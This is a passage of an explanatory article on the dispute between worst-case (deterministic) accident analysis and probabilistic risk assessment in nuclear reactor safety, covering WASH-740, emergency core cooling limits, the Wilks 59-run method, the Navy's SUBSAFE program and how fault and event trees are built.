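# Worst-Case Accident Analysis and Probabilistic Risk Assessment: The Dispute in High-Consequence Industries and Its Bearing on Uncertain Catastrophic Risks

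## Worst-case and probabilistic analysis: the basic ideas

Worst-case analysis and probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) are two methods for judging whether a dangerous installation is safe enough. Engineers developed both largely for nuclear reactors, and the builders of chemical plants, airliners and spacecraft use versions of each. In worst-case analysis, which specialists call deterministic safety analysis, engineers pick a few severe accidents, assume unfavorable conditions, and show that the design survives. In PRA, they list as many accident sequences as they can and estimate how often each will happen and how much harm it would do. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same plant, and the argument over how much weight each deserves goes back to the 1950s.

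The fuel in a water-cooled power reactor needs cooling even after the reactor shuts down, because radioactive decay continues to produce dangerous amounts of heat. If a large pipe breaks and the water drains away, the fuel can overheat and melt, and radioactive material can escape. Engineers call this a loss-of-coolant accident.

Worst-case analysis gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a plant would survive a particular accident. An engineer supposes, for example, that a pipe has broken, however unlikely that is, makes pessimistic assumptions about the equipment meant to handle the break, and calculates whether the fuel would stay cool enough. An accident chosen in advance for this kind of test is called a design-basis accident. An early form was the maximum credible accident, the worst one that analysts or regulators found believable.

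An analyst doing PRA asks how often each kind of accident will happen and what harm it will do. The large pipe break is one initiating event among many. A small leak, a stuck valve or a power cut at the pumps might also leave the fuel dry. The analyst uses diagrams called event trees and fault trees to trace what could follow from each event and to estimate the frequency of every outcome. One result is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) that would severely damage the fuel.

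Worst-case analysis still takes likelihood into account, but only once, at the start, when it limits the accidents considered to "credible" ones. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, define a worst-case scenario as the one with the highest consequence that is physically possible. A designer who applied that definition literally would have to assume that the pipe breaks and that the emergency cooling and containment building both fail too, and few reactors would pass. Someone therefore has to decide which combinations of failures are too far-fetched to count, and that decision is a rough judgment of probability, even if nobody writes down a number.

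### Defense in depth

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how American reactor safety began with "three D's": design-basis accidents, deterministic design and defense in depth. Wellock is the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US reactors. Defense in depth means having several independent barriers, so that no single failure leads to disaster. In a reactor, the barriers include the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel vessel around the core and the containment building around the vessel. Emergency cooling protects all of them.

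The idea depends on the barriers being independent. Suppose that three barriers each fail once in every 100 times they are needed. If their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. Now suppose that a single fire can disable two of them, and does so once in every 1,000 times they are needed. The chance of losing all three rises tenfold, to about one in 100,000, even though each barrier is almost as reliable as before. Engineers call the failure of several barriers from a single cause a common-cause failure. Wellock describes a real case in West Germany in which one defect disabled the relays of a reactor's emergency shutdown system despite its redundancy.

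This is also why a second identical pump adds less safety than it seems to. In the 1960s, General Electric proposed making emergency cooling so redundant that regulators could relax their requirements for the containment. Clifford Beck, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, replied that the company had missed the value of lines of defense "which differ in nature and in objective".

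In 1966, experts reviewing two large new plants recognized that a molten core might burn through the reactor vessel and then breach the containment, so the failure of the earlier barriers could cause the last one to fail. Alvin Weinberg, the longtime director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled that until then he and his colleagues had counted on containment to hold in every case. Afterwards they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable, and reactor safety, as he put it, became "probabilistic".

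### Risk as three questions

Anyone who argues that way needs a definition of risk with probability in it. The standard one comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. To analyze a risk, they wrote, is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each line of the answer is a triplet made of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set of them:

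$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

Kaplan and Garrick define a hazard as a set of scenarios, each paired with the damage it would cause but not with a probability. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it in a rowboat carries a great risk, while crossing it in the liner *Queen Elizabeth* carries a small one. By this definition, a statement of how many people a reactor accident could kill, without its probability, describes a hazard.

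Engineers often use a shorter definition of risk, probability multiplied by consequences, and TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives both definitions. Kaplan and Garrick thought the multiplication was misleading. An accident that kills one person every year and an accident that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years both average one death a year, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same problem. Kaplan and Garrick preferred "probability and consequence", which can be drawn as a curve with the amount of damage on the horizontal axis and the probability of at least that much damage on the vertical axis.

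They considered a single curve insufficient, because the analyst may have little confidence in where it lies. They therefore distinguished frequency from probability, which people often confuse. A frequency is what a count would show after very many trials, such as the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. A probability is a degree of belief. An analyst can then say, "I am 90 percent confident that accidents this large happen no more than once in 100,000 reactor-years." The accident rate in that sentence is a frequency, and the 90 percent is how strongly the analyst believes the rate is that low.

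### Kinds of uncertainty

The NRC makes a similar distinction in its guidance on using PRA. Some uncertainty is aleatory, meaning that it comes from chance variation. Suppose an emergency pump is known to have exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to start on each attempt. Nobody can predict which attempt will fail, and further study will not help.

The rest is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that study can reduce. Its simplest form, which the NRC calls parameter uncertainty, is not knowing the right number to use. If a new pump has started on all 50 attempts, its true failure rate could be one in 100 or one in 10,000, and 50 attempts are too few to show which.

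Model uncertainty is doubt about the theory behind the calculation. In the 1950s engineers knew that uranium and zirconium, both present in reactor cores, could react explosively with water under some conditions, but they did not fully understand which ones. A calculation that left out the reaction could have given the wrong answer even with perfect data on pumps and pipes. Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether the list of accidents leaves out any that matter. For example, a study of a plant's pumps might omit a flood that would disable all of them, and checking the study's arithmetic would not uncover the omission.

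Stephen Hanauer, another technical adviser at the AEC, had all three doubts about reactor PRA in the 1960s. In a passage Wellock quotes, he complained that analysts could not yet be sure they had considered every way a reactor could fail, that their model matched the failures that would really occur, or that they had enough data on failure rates. Collecting more data would address only the last of these doubts.

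Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first full PRA of nuclear plants (1975), made the completeness objection most forcefully. As Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase them, the list of possible accidents is infinite and any analysis is finite, so no amount of care will make its results trustworthy. Kaplan and Garrick accept the premise but give two replies. First, any alternative to building reactors also has unlisted accidents, so the objection alone is no reason to prefer one choice over another. Second, analysts can add a line to the table for "other" scenarios and estimate its frequency as they would any other, starting from the fact that nothing in that category has happened yet.

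The second reply is weaker than it seems. If 1,000 reactor-years have passed without an accident of some unlisted kind, then that kind almost certainly does not happen as often as once every 100 reactor-years. But an accident that happens once in 100,000 reactor-years would very probably not have occurred in that time either. Experience therefore rules out frequent unlisted accidents but provides little evidence about the rare ones, which are the concern for reactors. The first reply is logically sound, but it offers little reassurance when the unlisted accidents of one option could be far worse than those of another.

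### WASH-740

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress was considering the Price-Anderson bill, under which the government would cover up to $500 million of damage from a reactor accident beyond what private insurers would pay. Members of Congress wanted to know how large the damage could be, and the AEC responded with *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, a study carried out by Brookhaven National Laboratory and usually known by its document number, WASH-740.

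*Controlling the Atom*, Mazuzan and Walker's history of early nuclear regulation, gives the fullest account of the Brookhaven study. The Brookhaven group imagined a reactor about thirty miles from a major city. It was small by later standards and had run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly its full stock of fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms. The group analyzed three accidents. In the mildest, the containment would hold, and the public's losses would come from evacuation and from land it could not use. In the second, the gases and iodine would escape with a little of the strontium, killing between 2 and 900 people. In the worst, half of all the fission products would escape into the open air, killing up to 3,400 people, injuring up to 43,000 and causing about $7 billion of damage.

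The estimated death toll for the same release ranged from zero to 3,400, depending on the weather and the size of the particles. The authors added that some imaginable combinations of conditions would be even worse, and they declined to name an upper limit on damages because they had no way to calculate one. A worst-case estimate therefore still depends on how severe the analysts choose to make the conditions.

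The group considered three ways to estimate the probability. Operating history was too short to support statistics. The group also could not calculate the probability from the separate factors that cause or prevent accidents, because nobody could put dependable values on them. The remaining option was to ask experts, many of whom refused to give figures. Some thought the calculation impossible in principle, and others feared that a number would suggest more knowledge than they had. A few did give figures, which the group said had "no demonstrable basis in fact". For an accident that released fission products from the vessel but not from the containment, the estimates ranged from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 per reactor per year, a factor of ten. The experts disagreed far more about the most serious accident, a major release outside the containment, where the estimates ranged from one in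 100,000 to one in a billion, a factor of ten thousand.

The AEC called the probability "exceedingly low" and admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" exactly how low. On Kaplan and Garrick's later view, probability expresses a state of knowledge, so it is meant for cases where data is scarce. That is a fair answer to the experts who thought the task impossible. It does less for those who feared false confidence, unless the full range of estimates is reported with the number, and WASH-740 did not always do this. Using the most pessimistic estimate of accident probability, and assuming 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident, WASH-740 calculated that a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident was one in 50 million, compared with one in 5,000 for a car accident. This corresponds to one accident in 1,000 years, or an average of three deaths a year among some 170 million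 Americans. With the most optimistic estimate, the chance would have been 10,000 times smaller.

Devanney, a blogger who thinks regulators greatly exaggerate the harm from radiation, says the analysis confuses the chance of a release at one reactor in one year with the chance of a release somewhere in a large fleet over decades. This is partly unfair, because the figure of one in 50 million does assume 100 reactors. But his arithmetic is right. At one in 100,000 per reactor-year, a fleet of 1,000 reactors running for 50 years would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one such accident, so "exceedingly low" is a poor description of the risk.

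In the debate over the bill, each side cited the part of the study that supported its case. At the hearings in March 1957, Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, stressed the experts' belief that a major accident was very unlikely. Congressman Chet Holifield, the only committee member to dissent when the bill went forward in May, cited the worst case and warned that the government might be taking on several billion dollars of liability. General Electric had testified at the hearings that without the law it would stop work on the Dresden power station in Illinois. The company knew reactors as well as anyone, but a low probability of an accident was not enough to persuade it to build one, at least while it might have to pay for the damage.

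Wellock describes how the AEC tried again in 1964 and 1965. Reactors had grown, so the estimated consequences were worse, with perhaps 45,000 deaths in the worst case. One contractor had little operating data and could conclude only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year among 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which relied more on judgment, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in ten quadrillion. The two estimates don't conflict, since the contractor's figure was an upper limit, but no regulator could have based a decision on them. The AEC did not publish the update. Meanwhile, the original figures circulated without their qualifications, and Time judged that they had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument.

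The death toll frightened people but gave them no way to judge whether to expect the accident in their lifetimes, and the probability reassured few of those with something to lose. Engineers and their critics have drawn four conclusions from this kind of impasse. Some would design for the worst credible accident and keep doubtful probabilities out of safety decisions. Others would calculate the risk as well as they can, include the uncertainty, and spend money on safety where the calculated risk is highest. The NRC now does both, keeping its design-basis accidents and giving PRA what it calls "a major role" in regulation. Some critics distrust both methods because each covers only accidents that somebody has thought of.

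## The case for designing against the worst credible accident

Engineers can favor worst-case analysis without believing that the accident will ever happen. They reason that a designer can find out whether a plant would survive a broken pipe, but has no good way to find out how often such a pipe will break. *Design Basis Accidents* (Snell and co-author, 2009), a Canadian text on reactor safety, summarizes the instruction to the designer: protect against the accident regardless of "whether you think this accident is likely or not", and use the assumptions you have been given.

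### A large pipe break, step by step

The analysis starts with the choice of accident, which the regulator has already made for American water-cooled reactors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, usually cited as 10 CFR 50.46, covers pipe breaks up to a double-ended rupture of the largest pipe in the cooling system, in which the pipe breaks completely and water pours out of both ends. The plant's owner must also analyze smaller breaks and breaks in other places, because the largest break is not always the worst. At Palo Verde in Arizona, a break modeled at 80 percent of full size came closest to the limit on oxidation.

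The analyst then sets the state of the reactor at the moment of the break. Under the traditional assumptions in Appendix K to the NRC's reactor regulations, the analyst normally assumes that the reactor has been running at 102 percent of its licensed power, and sets its decay heat 20 percent higher than a standard formula predicts.

The analyst next assumes the single component failure that would do the most damage, because the single-failure criterion requires a safety function to work after any one component fails. The emergency cooling must also work without grid power. In a typical case, the pipe breaks, the grid supply fails, and one of the plant's two emergency diesel generators does not start. Half the pumps then have no power, and the other half must cool the core alone.

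The criterion is based on the number of failures, regardless of how likely they are. An analyst who removes one component at a time will therefore miss a common-cause failure, such as a manufacturing defect that stops both generators.

A computer model then calculates the pressure, water level and temperature in the core over the following minutes. Where the physics is uncertain, the analyst uses a formula that errs on the bad side. For the reaction between steam and the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, Appendix K prescribes the Baker-Just equation, which predicts more oxidation than newer equations do. Mendizábal and Pelayo, in the European Nuclear Society's *Licensing and Harmonisation* (2008), put the whole procedure into one line. If $M$ is the model, $X_{\text{lim}}$ the set of pessimistic inputs and $L$ the limit, the plant passes when

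$$M(X_{\text{lim}}) < L$$

American regulations set three numerical limits for this accident. The hottest point of the cladding must not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). Oxidation must not consume more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point. The hydrogen produced must not exceed 1 percent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must continue for as long as necessary. Palo Verde's analysis gave a peak cladding temperature of 2,110 °F, which is 90 °F below the limit.

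Regulators are most rigorous in calculating the consequences. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) explains that they treat likelihood only roughly, by sorting accidents into groups and setting stricter limits for the more frequent ones.

### Where the limits came from

Most water-cooled reactors have used fuel cladding made of Zircaloy, a zirconium alloy. In very hot steam, Zircaloy absorbs oxygen and becomes brittle long before it melts. Emergency cooling water can then shatter the brittle tubes, and the pieces may block the flow of water needed to cool the fuel. The limits on temperature and oxidation are meant to prevent this. *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution Toward Fuel Fragmentation* (Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues, 2026) describes both limits as surrogates for a core that water can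 still cool.

*The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) traces both limits to a 1973 AEC hearing. The main evidence came from Hobson, a researcher at Oak Ridge, who oxidized Zircaloy tubes in steam, quenched them in water, cut them into rings and squeezed the rings. For tubes heated to no more than 2,200 °F, he could predict whether a ring would bend or snap from how much of the wall was still normally ductile metal. The prediction failed at 2,400 °F, where six samples all snapped after only two minutes at that temperature, although the normally ductile layer still made up more than 65 percent of the wall. The hotter metal had dissolved more oxygen, which made even that layer brittle.

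The AEC therefore set the limit at 2,200 °F, the highest temperature at which the prediction still worked. Later work at Argonne National Laboratory suggested that the dangerous change begins somewhere between about 2,190 and 2,280 °F in cladding that has absorbed a lot of hydrogen. If so, the limit is at most about 80 degrees below the danger point and may be slightly above it. Most of the protection at a plant that meets the limit would then come from the pessimistic calculation.

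The oxidation limit came from the same rings. At 275 °F, about the temperature of the water that refills the core, the rings could still bend a little as long as brittle layers made up no more than 44 percent of the wall. The AEC's staff used the Baker-Just equation to convert this into a limit of 17 percent oxidation. Hache and Chung point out that a more realistic equation would have given a limit below 17 percent. An analyst who switches to the more realistic equation but keeps the 17 percent limit therefore gives up some of the protection.

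The commissioners had also seen experiments in which oxidized tubes survived sudden cooling. They found the results reassuring but refused to base the limit on them, because they doubted that anyone could calculate all the forces on a fuel rod during a real accident. A tube that can still bend is more likely to survive a force nobody has calculated. Later experiments supported their caution. Tubes that could shrink freely survived sudden cooling by a large margin, and in one series they failed only at about 20 percent oxidation. When Japanese researchers clamped the tubes in place, the 17 percent limit was still adequate, but the margin was no longer large.

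The commissioners apparently did not know how much hydrogen would matter. Cladding absorbs hydrogen during its years in a reactor, and can absorb more during the accident near where a tube has burst. Hache and Chung report that above about 700 parts per million of hydrogen, Zircaloy can become brittle even with less than 17 percent oxidation. Hobson had tested new tubes, which contained little hydrogen. The NRC proposed to revise the limits in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), and in 2016 its staff asked the commissioners to approve a final version. In July 2026 the regulation still contained the 17 percent limit.

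The limit on hydrogen gas, which the AEC had already included in its interim criteria of 1971, has a different purpose. Zirconium and steam react to release hydrogen, which can burn or explode inside the containment. The NRC's general design rules call for keeping the reaction to "negligible amounts", and the 1 percent limit sets a figure for that. If a core has 25 tonnes of zirconium cladding and 1 percent of it reacts, the reaction produces about 11 kilograms of hydrogen. That would make up roughly 0.2 percent of the gas in a large containment of 60,000 cubic meters. Hydrogen needs a concentration of about 4 percent to burn in air, so the margin is nearly twentyfold if the gas spreads evenly.

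### Best estimate plus uncertainty

An analyst who makes every assumption pessimistic learns that the plant passes, but not how close it would really come to damage. In 1988 the NRC began to allow another method, best estimate plus uncertainty. The analyst uses a realistic model with uncertain inputs, such as the decay heat and the flow through the break. A computer repeatedly picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, simulates the accident, and records the highest cladding temperature. The plant must stay within the limits with a "high level of probability", which the NRC takes to mean 95 percent.

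The usual number of runs is 59, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Let $T$ be the temperature that only 5 percent of all possible runs would exceed. Nobody knows $T$, but each random run has a 95 percent chance of falling below it. The chance that 59 runs all fall below it is

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.0485$$

So the analyst can be just over 95 percent confident that the hottest of the 59 runs is above $T$. If that run stays under 2,200 °F, the analyst can be equally confident that at least 95 percent of all possible runs would too. With 58 runs, the chance that they all fall below $T$ would be 5.1 percent, slightly too high. The method, named after the statistician Samuel Wilks, works for any distribution of temperatures. A joint claim about all three limits takes 124 runs by the usual extension of the rule.

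The guarantee holds only if the analyst accepts the 59 runs as they come. Someone who disliked the hottest result and drew another 59 would no longer have 95 percent confidence. The guarantee also depends on the model, because if the model leaves out an important chemical reaction, all 59 runs will leave it out.

The 95 percent applies only after the pipe has broken and the assumed equipment has failed. It is not the chance that the reactor is safe, because the analyst has not estimated how often either will happen. For this reason, Mendizábal and Pelayo, who work for Spain's nuclear regulator, consider the contrast between "conservative" and "realistic" methods a little misleading. In both, the analyst picks a severe accident in advance and adds failures to it. Best estimate plus uncertainty is therefore still worst-case analysis, and it uses probability only to describe how well the model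 predicts the result.

### How well the arguments hold up

Defenders of worst-case analysis can point to experiments like Hobson's. A laboratory can heat a tube, quench it and squeeze it, and a critic who doubts the result can repeat the test. No comparable experiment can show that a pipe breaks only once in 100,000 years. But the experiment has to resemble the accident. Armstrong and colleagues found that researchers testing heavily used fuel had heated it by 5 °C per second, a rate that they inherited from early brittleness studies and that does not match a real loss of coolant. The results may therefore not apply to every such accident.

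Doing without failure statistics is most attractive when failures are very rare. Snell and his co-author advise skepticism about estimates that a reactor's pressure vessel will burst less than once in a million years, or even once in 100 million, because nobody could derive such numbers from experience. But the vessel is also a hard case for their method, because very few reactors could survive a sudden burst. In a water-cooled reactor, it could destroy the fuel, the cooling system and the containment almost at once. The designers of one Russian heating reactor put a second vessel around the first, but this would be too expensive for a large power reactor. Regulators instead rely on strict manufacturing and inspection to make a burst very unlikely. They can require protection against a broken pipe without estimating how often pipes break, but they need at least a rough probability of a vessel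 burst to justify not requiring protection against it.

Canadian experience supports the claim that worst-case requirements are hard to weaken by argument. In 1952 an accident damaged the core of NRX, a research reactor in Ontario, partly because dirt could interfere with its complicated shutdown system. Canadian practice afterwards required designers to analyze each accident as if one shutdown system had failed completely, however unlikely that was. Canada's CANDU power reactors had a very different shutdown system, and their builders could also argue that even the worst accident without it would not break the containment. But that analysis was speculative, and they eventually added a second, fully independent system. If the rule had depended on an estimated probability, they could have argued that the first system was reliable enough.

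Fixed limits are hard to change, which can also keep a poor one in place. The 17 percent limit remains 25 years after Hache and Chung described its weakness, and despite opposing petitions. The NRC's *Technical Safety Analysis of PRM-50-93/95* concerns a 2009 petition claiming that parts of the rules were not conservative enough. Another petition, which the NRC opened for comment in 2022, asked it to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a different approach. A fixed limit also depends on the regulator's commitment to it. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in 2026, would let companies submit risk-informed alternatives to the existing acceptance criteria.

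The most ambitious claim is that a plant built for the worst case will also cope with many milder accidents that nobody listed. The AEC, for example, reasoned that cladding tubes that can still bend after a large pipe break should also withstand a later earthquake or rough handling, without anyone having to predict either in detail.

But the claim depends on what "milder" means. Mendizábal and Pelayo say that one accident bounds another if the model gives a worse result for the first, such as a higher cladding temperature. An accident can be milder by that measure and still require different equipment. After a large break, the pressure falls quickly, and pumps that deliver a lot of water at low pressure can refill the reactor. A small leak may leave the pressure too high for those pumps. It could therefore damage the fuel in a plant equipped only for a large break, which is why the NRC requires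 analysis of a range of breaks. The operators' response also matters, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979, when a valve stuck open and the crew cut back the emergency cooling.

Floods and fires pose a different problem because they can disable several systems at once. The large pipe break may be far more violent than a flooded basement, but a plant designed to withstand the loss of one generator may not withstand the loss of both. The claim holds best when the unlisted accident strains the same barrier in a similar way and leaves the same equipment working.

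### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's SUBSAFE program takes the preference for checkable evidence further than reactor regulators do. In April 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, and that the crew could not bring the boat back to the surface. The Navy set up SUBSAFE the same year. Its purpose is limited to keeping water out of the hull and making sure that a submarine can recover if some gets in.

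To certify a submarine, the Navy requires what it calls objective quality evidence, meaning records of observations, measurements or tests that another person can verify. For a weld, this might be an X-ray and a record of the material used. An estimate that the weld has a one-in-a-million chance of failing does not count, because nobody can check that number by examining the weld. If a required record is missing, the builder has to produce the evidence or repeat the work, however unlikely a defect is. In the reactor calculation described above, the analyst assumes that the surviving pumps and pipes match the drawings. Requiring objective quality evidence provides a way to check that assumption.

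The Navy counts 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has lost one since, *Scorpion* in 1968, with 99 men aboard. *Scorpion* did not have SUBSAFE certification, and no certified submarine has been lost.

Chance is a poor explanation for so large a change. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 21 submarines in the 63 years after 1963. Even at the rate between 1946 and 1963, when it lost three, it would have lost about ten. That shorter period excludes the primitive early boats and the world wars, which might have inflated the old rate.

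It is much harder to say how much of the improvement SUBSAFE caused. Of those three submarines, *Cochino* sank after battery explosions and a fire, and *Stickleback* sank after a collision with another ship. SUBSAFE's certification does not aim to prevent either kind of accident. If losses from fire and collision also fell, other changes must have helped. The Navy was also replacing its diesel submarines with nuclear ones and improving its training and sonar, and it had no comparable fleet without SUBSAFE to measure the program against. Submarine operation does not rely on worst-case rules alone, either. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared five industries and concluded that all five, including submarine operation, combine firm guarantees with probability estimates.

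The perfect record of the certified boats is also limited as statistical evidence, by the same arithmetic as the 59 runs. Suppose the Navy has operated an average of 80 certified submarines for 60 years, or 4,800 submarine-years. With no losses in that time, one can be 95 percent confident that the true loss rate is below about one in 1,600 submarine-years, which is impressive for vessels that work deep under water. But if the true rate were one in 5,000, the Navy would have had nearly a 40 percent chance of seeing no losses.

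## The case for calculating probabilities

In 1966, while the AEC was reviewing plans for a General Electric reactor at Dresden, Illinois, and a Westinghouse reactor at Indian Point, New York, experts realized that a molten core might breach the containment. Engineers began to call the problem the China syndrome, after a joke that the core would melt all the way to China. The discovery meant that a worst-case analysis of a large reactor could no longer rule out harm outside the plant, and it led Alvin Weinberg to call reactor safety "probabilistic".

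Some members of the AEC's advisory committee wanted stronger containments and several kinds of safety systems, while General Electric preferred to rely on emergency cooling. Wellock reports that the company also complained more broadly that the AEC's design-basis accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. It argued that studying the whole range of accidents would do more for safety. An AEC task force endorsed the reliance on cooling. The AEC's 1965 draft design rules had required a containment that could survive a complete failure of emergency cooling, but the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin".

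The AEC was now relying on a low probability that nobody had calculated. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the advisory committee, used a simple calculation to argue that an ordinary disturbance could be more dangerous than a broken pipe because it happened so much more often. Minor disturbances, such as an interruption in the water supply to the steam system, happen at a typical plant about once a year and trigger an automatic shutdown. Epler estimated that the shutdown would fail about once in 1,000 attempts, so a country with 1,000 reactors could expect one failed shutdown every year. The reactor makers put the chance of failure far lower.

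### Farmer's curve

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British reactor safety expert, proposed that analysts consider a whole spectrum of accidents, each with its own probability and consequences, instead of dividing accidents into credible and incredible ones. He considered that division arbitrary, because a designer must protect fully against an accident just on the credible side of the line and may ignore one just beyond it, even if the two are almost equally likely. Farmer graphed how often a reactor might release various amounts of radioactive iodine-131, and used international health standards to set a limit on how often each amount could be released, so that small releases could happen fairly often but large ones had to be very rare.

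The simplest limit would keep frequency multiplied by release constant, so that a release ten times larger would have to be ten times rarer. Farmer bent his curve to be stricter about large releases, because he believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. If $f$ is the frequency, $C$ the size of the release and $k$ a constant, one can write such a limit as

$$f \times C^{a} = k$$

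with $a$ greater than 1. If $a$ is 1.5, a release ten times larger must be about 32 times rarer. No reactor data can show what $a$ should be, because it expresses how much worse people consider a large accident to be.

A designer can't use the curve without first estimating the frequency and size of the plant's possible releases. An engineer who left an unsigned comment under NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history on the agency's blog, says he ran into this problem in 1968. His superiors at the British atomic energy authority had asked him to improve a reactor design with Farmer's curve, and he found he would have to analyze the whole plant first. He also says he persuaded Farmer to reduce the exponent from 1.5 to 1, which would have removed the extra strictness toward large accidents. An unsigned comment is weak evidence for that story. Beattie (1975), in *Rationale of Reactor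 Site Selection for Public Safety*, simply assumed that a reactor met Farmer's limit and calculated the highest risk to any one member of the public from that assumption.

### How a PRA works

In 1953, General Electric's statisticians at the Hanford weapons plant in Washington State tried to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster. They planned to break the disaster into a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimate the chance of each, and combine the results. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes how the company gave up after eight months. Its staff could not imagine all the paths to failure, and none of the statisticians or engineers knew both statistics and reactors. Part of the method they lacked came from Bell Labs, which developed fault trees in 1962 for the American ballistic missile program.

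A PRA begins with a list of initiating events. For a water-cooled reactor, most of these are either leaks of cooling water or transients, which are disturbances, such as a power cut, that require the reactor to shut down.

The analyst then draws an event tree for each initiating event. The tree starts with, say, a broken pipe and splits in two at every safety system that should respond. On one branch the system works and on the other it fails, so each path through the tree is a different accident sequence. An initiating event followed by four systems gives $2^4 = 16$ paths, but some are impossible. If the first system is the electricity supply and the other three cannot run without it, the eight paths that follow a power failure reduce to one, leaving nine paths in total.

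To find how often a sequence will happen, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each failure along the path:

$$f_{\text{sequence}} = f_{\text{initiating event}} \times P_1 \times P_2 \times \cdots$$

Each $P$ has to be the probability of failure given everything that has already gone wrong. For example, a pump that normally starts reliably may be much less reliable in a room full of steam.

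Complete failures of safety systems are too rare to provide good statistics. The analyst therefore uses a fault tree to work backwards from the failure of a system to the failures of its parts. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) gives the example of the electricity supply to a reactor's safety equipment. The equipment needs alternating current to run and direct current for its controls, so losing either one stops it. The analyst joins the two failures with an OR gate and adds their probabilities. If each has a probability of one in 1,000, the probability that the supply fails is about two in 1,000. The plant loses alternating current only if both the outside grid and its own diesel generators fail. The analyst joins these two failures with an AND gate and, if they are independent, multiplies their probabilities. The analyst extends the tree downward until it reaches parts with usable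 failure records.

A large fault tree can contain thousands of parts, and a computer reduces it to minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that disables the system, but would not if any one of those failures were removed. Suppose two pumps draw water through one valve, and either pump can cool the core alone. Failure of the valve is one minimal cut set, and failure of both pumps is another. If the valve sticks once in a million times and each pump fails once in 100, the pumps are the greater danger, since both fail once in 10,000 times even if their failures are independent. But an engineer applying the single-failure criterion would object to the valve and accept the pumps.

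The *Reactor Safety Study* took its failure rates from many industries. The few hundred reactor-years of experience available were not enough to estimate rates for most components, so the analysts also used records from chemical plants and fossil-fuel power stations. Specialists then adjusted the rates for parts that would have to work in radiation or hot steam.

The trees include human errors, such as leaving a valve closed after testing a pump, as well as equipment failures. The NRC team found that mistakes, testing and maintenance were often more likely than mechanical faults to disable a system. Human error is also an important source of common-cause failures, because the same people often look after both halves of a redundant system. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that fail because someone maintained both incorrectly.

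### One sequence in numbers

Suppose that a certain pipe breaks 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. Two pump trains, each consisting of a pump with its own valves and power supply, can then cool the core. Either is enough, and each fails once in every 100 times that the plant needs it. If their failures are independent, the frequency of a pipe break followed by the loss of both trains is

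$$0.0005 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.00000005$$

or 5 in 100 million a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each train's failures come from a cause that disables both trains, such as a batch of faulty switches. The probability of a shared failure is $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$. The probability that a given train fails for its own reasons is the remaining 0.009. Both trains can fail through the shared cause or through two separate failures, so the probability of losing both is approximately

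$$0.001 + (0.009 \times 0.009) = 0.001081$$

When multiplied by the frequency of the pipe break, this gives

$$0.0005 \times 0.001081 \approx 0.00000054$$

or 5.4 in 10 million a year, about eleven times the first answer. Each train is as reliable as before. The shared cause now accounts for about 93 percent of the sequence's frequency, although it accounts for only a tenth of the failures of each train.

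The result depends heavily on the guess that a tenth of the failures have a shared cause. The NRC team called common-cause failures the most uncertain area of its study, because a reactor has too many components to check every possible interaction. The team looked for shared equipment, operators and surroundings while drawing the trees. It also calculated the most that an overlooked common cause could add, and re-examined the systems where this was large.

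Since most of the numbers in a PRA are uncertain, analysts give each failure rate a range. In the *Reactor Safety Study*, most ranges extended a factor of 3 or 10 above and below the central value. A computer then samples these ranges repeatedly, as in best estimate plus uncertainty, to find how widely the answers vary. In the pipe-break example, suppose the frequency of the break and the probability of the shared failure could each be ten times too high or too low. The answer could be wrong by a factor of 100 if both errors went in the same direction, but they will often partly cancel. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the combined factor is about $10^{\sqrt{2}} \approx 26$. The frequency of the sequence would then lie between about 2 in 100 million and 1.4 in 100,000 a year.

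This wide range is still too narrow if the analyst's errors are related. For example, if both numbers came from the same optimistic source, both are probably too low.

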